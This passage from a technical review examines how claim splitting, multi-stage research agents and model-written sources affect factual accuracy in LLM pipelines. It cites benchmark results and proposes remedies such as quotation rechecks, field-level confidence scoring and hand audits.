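They took 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and used a model to split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators labelled each smaller claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours, except those whose truth was unresolved. The table gives macro-F1.

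| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with all the evidence | 58.7 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with all the evidence | 58.1 |
| Small claims with Qwen3's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 59.6 |
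| Small claims with Qwen3's own verdicts, each with all the evidence | 43.4 |

Splitting claims clearly helped when people had matched the evidence to each smaller claim and supplied the correct verdicts. This result is an upper limit because the model was told whether each part was true. With the evidence repeated in full, the gain was too small to be sure of. Combining uncertain verdicts with repeated evidence gave the worst result, although the rows with Qwen3's own verdicts appear to come from a smaller test set and varied more between runs.

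Splitting didn't help on two other collections, which had no verdicts or evidence for the small claims. For COVID-19 claims, the score went from 73.7 to 72.5, a difference that could be due to chance. For a larger collection covering many subjects, it fell from 75.5 to 68.8, a clear loss.

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a model that answers "unverified" when unsure does less damage than one that commits to wrong verdicts, but their scores give this little support. They compared Qwen3, which answered "unverified" for 15.8% of the small claims, with a smaller network that did so for 35%. The rumour scores based on the two sets of verdicts were nearly the same. When each claim had its own evidence, the score was 58.4 with the smaller network's verdicts and 59.6 with Qwen3's. When the evidence was repeated, the scores were 44.2 and 43.4.

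In other tests, the effect of splitting claims ranges from almost none to a large loss in performance. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, reports almost no change for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on more complex claims. Splitting lowered its average score from 73.3 to 65.7, and its score on claims that take four linked facts to check from 67.0 to 53.1.

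Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the link between facts. "The engineer who designed the Harwick bridge also designed the Elmford bridge" might become "An engineer designed the Harwick bridge" and "An engineer designed the Elmford bridge". Both claims would still be true if different engineers designed the two bridges. Zheng and Lee describe a simpler failure. GPT-4o split a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team had lost all their international matches, and one of the resulting claims was that Ronaldo "has a team", which was not the point of the original.

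Splitting statements too little also causes errors. When Magomere and colleagues examined their system's mistakes, they repeatedly found statements with several parts that the system had not split and had accepted because the evidence supported some of the parts.

These results matter most for a pipeline that combines the verdicts on small claims into one verdict. A pipeline that writes from recorded claims can keep them separate and already stores a passage for each, which is close to the arrangement that worked best. But without any verdicts, small claims with their own evidence scored slightly below the unsplit rumour, so storing the right passage doesn't replace checking each claim against it. A claim that depends on a link between facts should not be split.

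### Tracing errors through a research agent

In a research agent, each model may work from notes that another model wrote, so an early mistake can carry through many later steps. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced such mistakes through AI-Q (Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

All three divide the work in a similar way. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each component's output only with what that component had received. GPT-5 mini did the checking, one sentence at a time:

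1. It copies every passage from the input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination, here meaning that the component's input doesn't support it.
2. It removes passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the component relied on uncited material.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the component dropped them.
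4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If those don't support the sentence, its citations are incomplete.

For snippets copied from a page, the test asks only whether the page supports the snippet.

To find where an error in the final report began, the program checks the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly, the program checks the component that supplied the supporting passage, and continues backward until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

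Two annotators labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels matched this method's for 76% of the sentences, and they agreed with its supporting passages 75% of the time. With so few sentences, the true rate of agreement on labels could be from about 63% to 86%, so small differences between components mean little.

The table gives the share of sentences or snippets with any of these errors, from 20 research questions.

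| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summarise one page | None | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise all pages from a search | 62.0% | None | None |
| Plan the report | 22.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | None | 61.6% | None |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

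"None" means that the system has no such component.

Components that handled one document at a time made far fewer errors than almost all the others. This supports extracting claims from each document separately, as CAMS does, and combining them afterwards. But the comparison isn't controlled, because a commercial search service wrote AI-Q's summaries of several pages, GPT-5 nano wrote MS-Agent's summaries of single pages, and the test for snippets was easier.

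The choice of model mattered too. TrajectoryKit uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, for everything, and hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports. Hirsch and colleagues often found an invented statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, where stronger models assemble the report, most of the final errors were faulty citations.

The program traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. It works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so these figures can leave out an earlier mistake that led to the same sentence.

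One error in AI-Q passed through every stage. The search service's summary stated that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, although none of the pages it had retrieved mentioned this. The researcher repeated the statement and added URLs from the search. The orchestrator condensed it to "plans" to share the data and cited three real articles. The researcher and orchestrator had both followed their input faithfully, so checking the report against the researcher's notes would not have caught the error.

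In another case, the researcher invented commands for scheduling computer capacity on Google's cloud service and cited a real documentation page. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a vague description, which made the fabrication harder to spot.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the raw snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use uncited information.

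| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Raw snippets instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without affecting quality. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the gain could be partly luck. The case for snippets is somewhat stronger, because they also raised precision by 6.5 points. They are also easy to try, since the system had already collected them.

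### When a model wrote the source

A model wrote the researcher's notes in those systems, but the original web pages behind them still exist. Some pipelines extract claims from documents that a model wrote. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Jeff Wang, 2026) describes one that collected 5.5 million facts about 409,820 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets.

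A Qwen model first wrote a short Chinese article on each species from a set of catalogues. A second model, Xiaomi's MiMo, then read the article and filled in up to 25 traits, such as adult size or the temperature the species needs. For each trait it gave a value, a quotation and a confidence of high or medium. The pipeline rejected 9.5% of the candidate values because the quotation wasn't in the article, and the model left another 37.5% blank.

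Suppose the first model wrongly wrote in an article that a plant is harmless to cats. The second model would copy the sentence correctly, the program would find the quotation, and the database would show the false claim as a sourced fact, perhaps with high confidence. Wang says the checks cover only the step from article to database, and leaves the accuracy of the articles to a separate paper.

The quotation check also seems to have been less strict in practice than described. The filter should have admitted only exact matches, but a later search of the main text found only 90.1% of the stored quotations. Wang explains that some quotations came from other database fields and that quotation marks in the text can break the search. At most 246,041 of the 536,231 quotations that the search missed came from those other fields, so more than half were missed because of quotation marks or for some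 other reason.

Wang judged 100 quotations by hand, leaving out safety-related traits, and found that all of them supported the stored value. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or around 190,000 of the 5.1 million facts in that group. In a separate check of 50 facts about toxicity to people or pets, Wang accepted all 50. Wang also built the pipeline, and no other reviewer had checked any of the published facts.

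A provenance record should therefore state whether a person or a model wrote the document, and which model. If a model drew on catalogues or other documents, the pipeline should extract from those instead. If they are no longer available, the model-written document should get a low source trust score and count as no more than one origin, however many pages repeat it.

### Remedies

**Rechecking each claim against its quotation** is the remedy that needs the fewest resources, and in CAMS it raised the share of claims that their own quotations support from 90% to 94%. If the recheck removed no supported claims, it caught about four in ten of the unsupported ones. Without the score for how well a claim's own passages support it, the share of claims in the finished summaries that people judged supported fell from 89% to 86%. The recheck should include the sentences around the quotation, because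 the quotation alone can't reveal a wrong name.

Exact data allow a stricter check. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with figures from company filings and uses a logic program to test the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

Cleanlab, the company where Goh and Mueller work, developed CONSTRUCT, a method for scoring each extracted field. It sends the document and the extracted fields to a checking model five times, with different instructions, and averages the scores for each field. Some calls rate every field, some rate the whole output, and some list the fields that look wrong before giving an overall rating.

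In their example, an invoice for $1,530.00 is dated 12 February 2024, but the extracted data give $1,530.50 and 31 February. The method scores the supplier's name at 0.99, the currency at 0.98, the amount at 0.16 and the date at 0.03. An ordinary average of these would be 0.54, which hides two serious errors. CONSTRUCT therefore uses a harmonic mean when it turns field scores into a score for the document:

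4 / (1/0.99 + 1/0.98 + 1/0.16 + 1/0.03) = 0.10

One very low score lowers the result, as it should when a single wrong field spoils the document. The method combines this result with its other ratings of the whole output, giving the invoice a final score of 0.18.

In Goh and Mueller's tests, CONSTRUCT was better than the alternatives at ranking faulty documents for all five models and all four tasks. It was also better at finding faulty fields than asking about each field separately, and it used less computing. These results come from the method's own developers. The scores are meant for ranking items for review, not as probabilities. CONSTRUCT scores only the fields in the schema, so it can flag a field that the extractor wrongly left empty but can't find a fact that the schema has no field for.

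**Checking with a different model** may help because a second model may not repeat the extractor's misreading, although the earlier studies of shared errors show that it often will. Goh and Mueller used GPT-4.1 mini to check output from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a cheaper model can usefully check a stronger one. However, GPT-4.1 mini also checked its own output, and they didn't measure how much using a different model adds. This remedy has a good rationale but less direct evidence than the others.

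A hand audit should sample both stored claims and source passages. By drawing stored claims at random and reading the full passage behind each, a reviewer can find lost qualifiers, wrong names and bad merges. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start with random passages, list the facts in them, and look for each one in the database. If 20 of 100 facts are missing, the true omission rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which is accurate enough to decide whether the extractor needs work. The reviewer should not have built the pipeline, and should take extra samples of claims about safety, money or named people.

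It helps to keep the original passage available, because the verifier, the writing model and the reader may each need more than the short quotation. The best direct evidence comes from AI-Q, which improved when its writing model received raw snippets instead of another model's notes. CAMS hides the documents from its writing model to stop it from adding unapproved facts. A builder who follows that design can show the passages to the verifier instead, so that it can restore a missing condition such as "while the river is below flood level" before the sentence reaches a reader.
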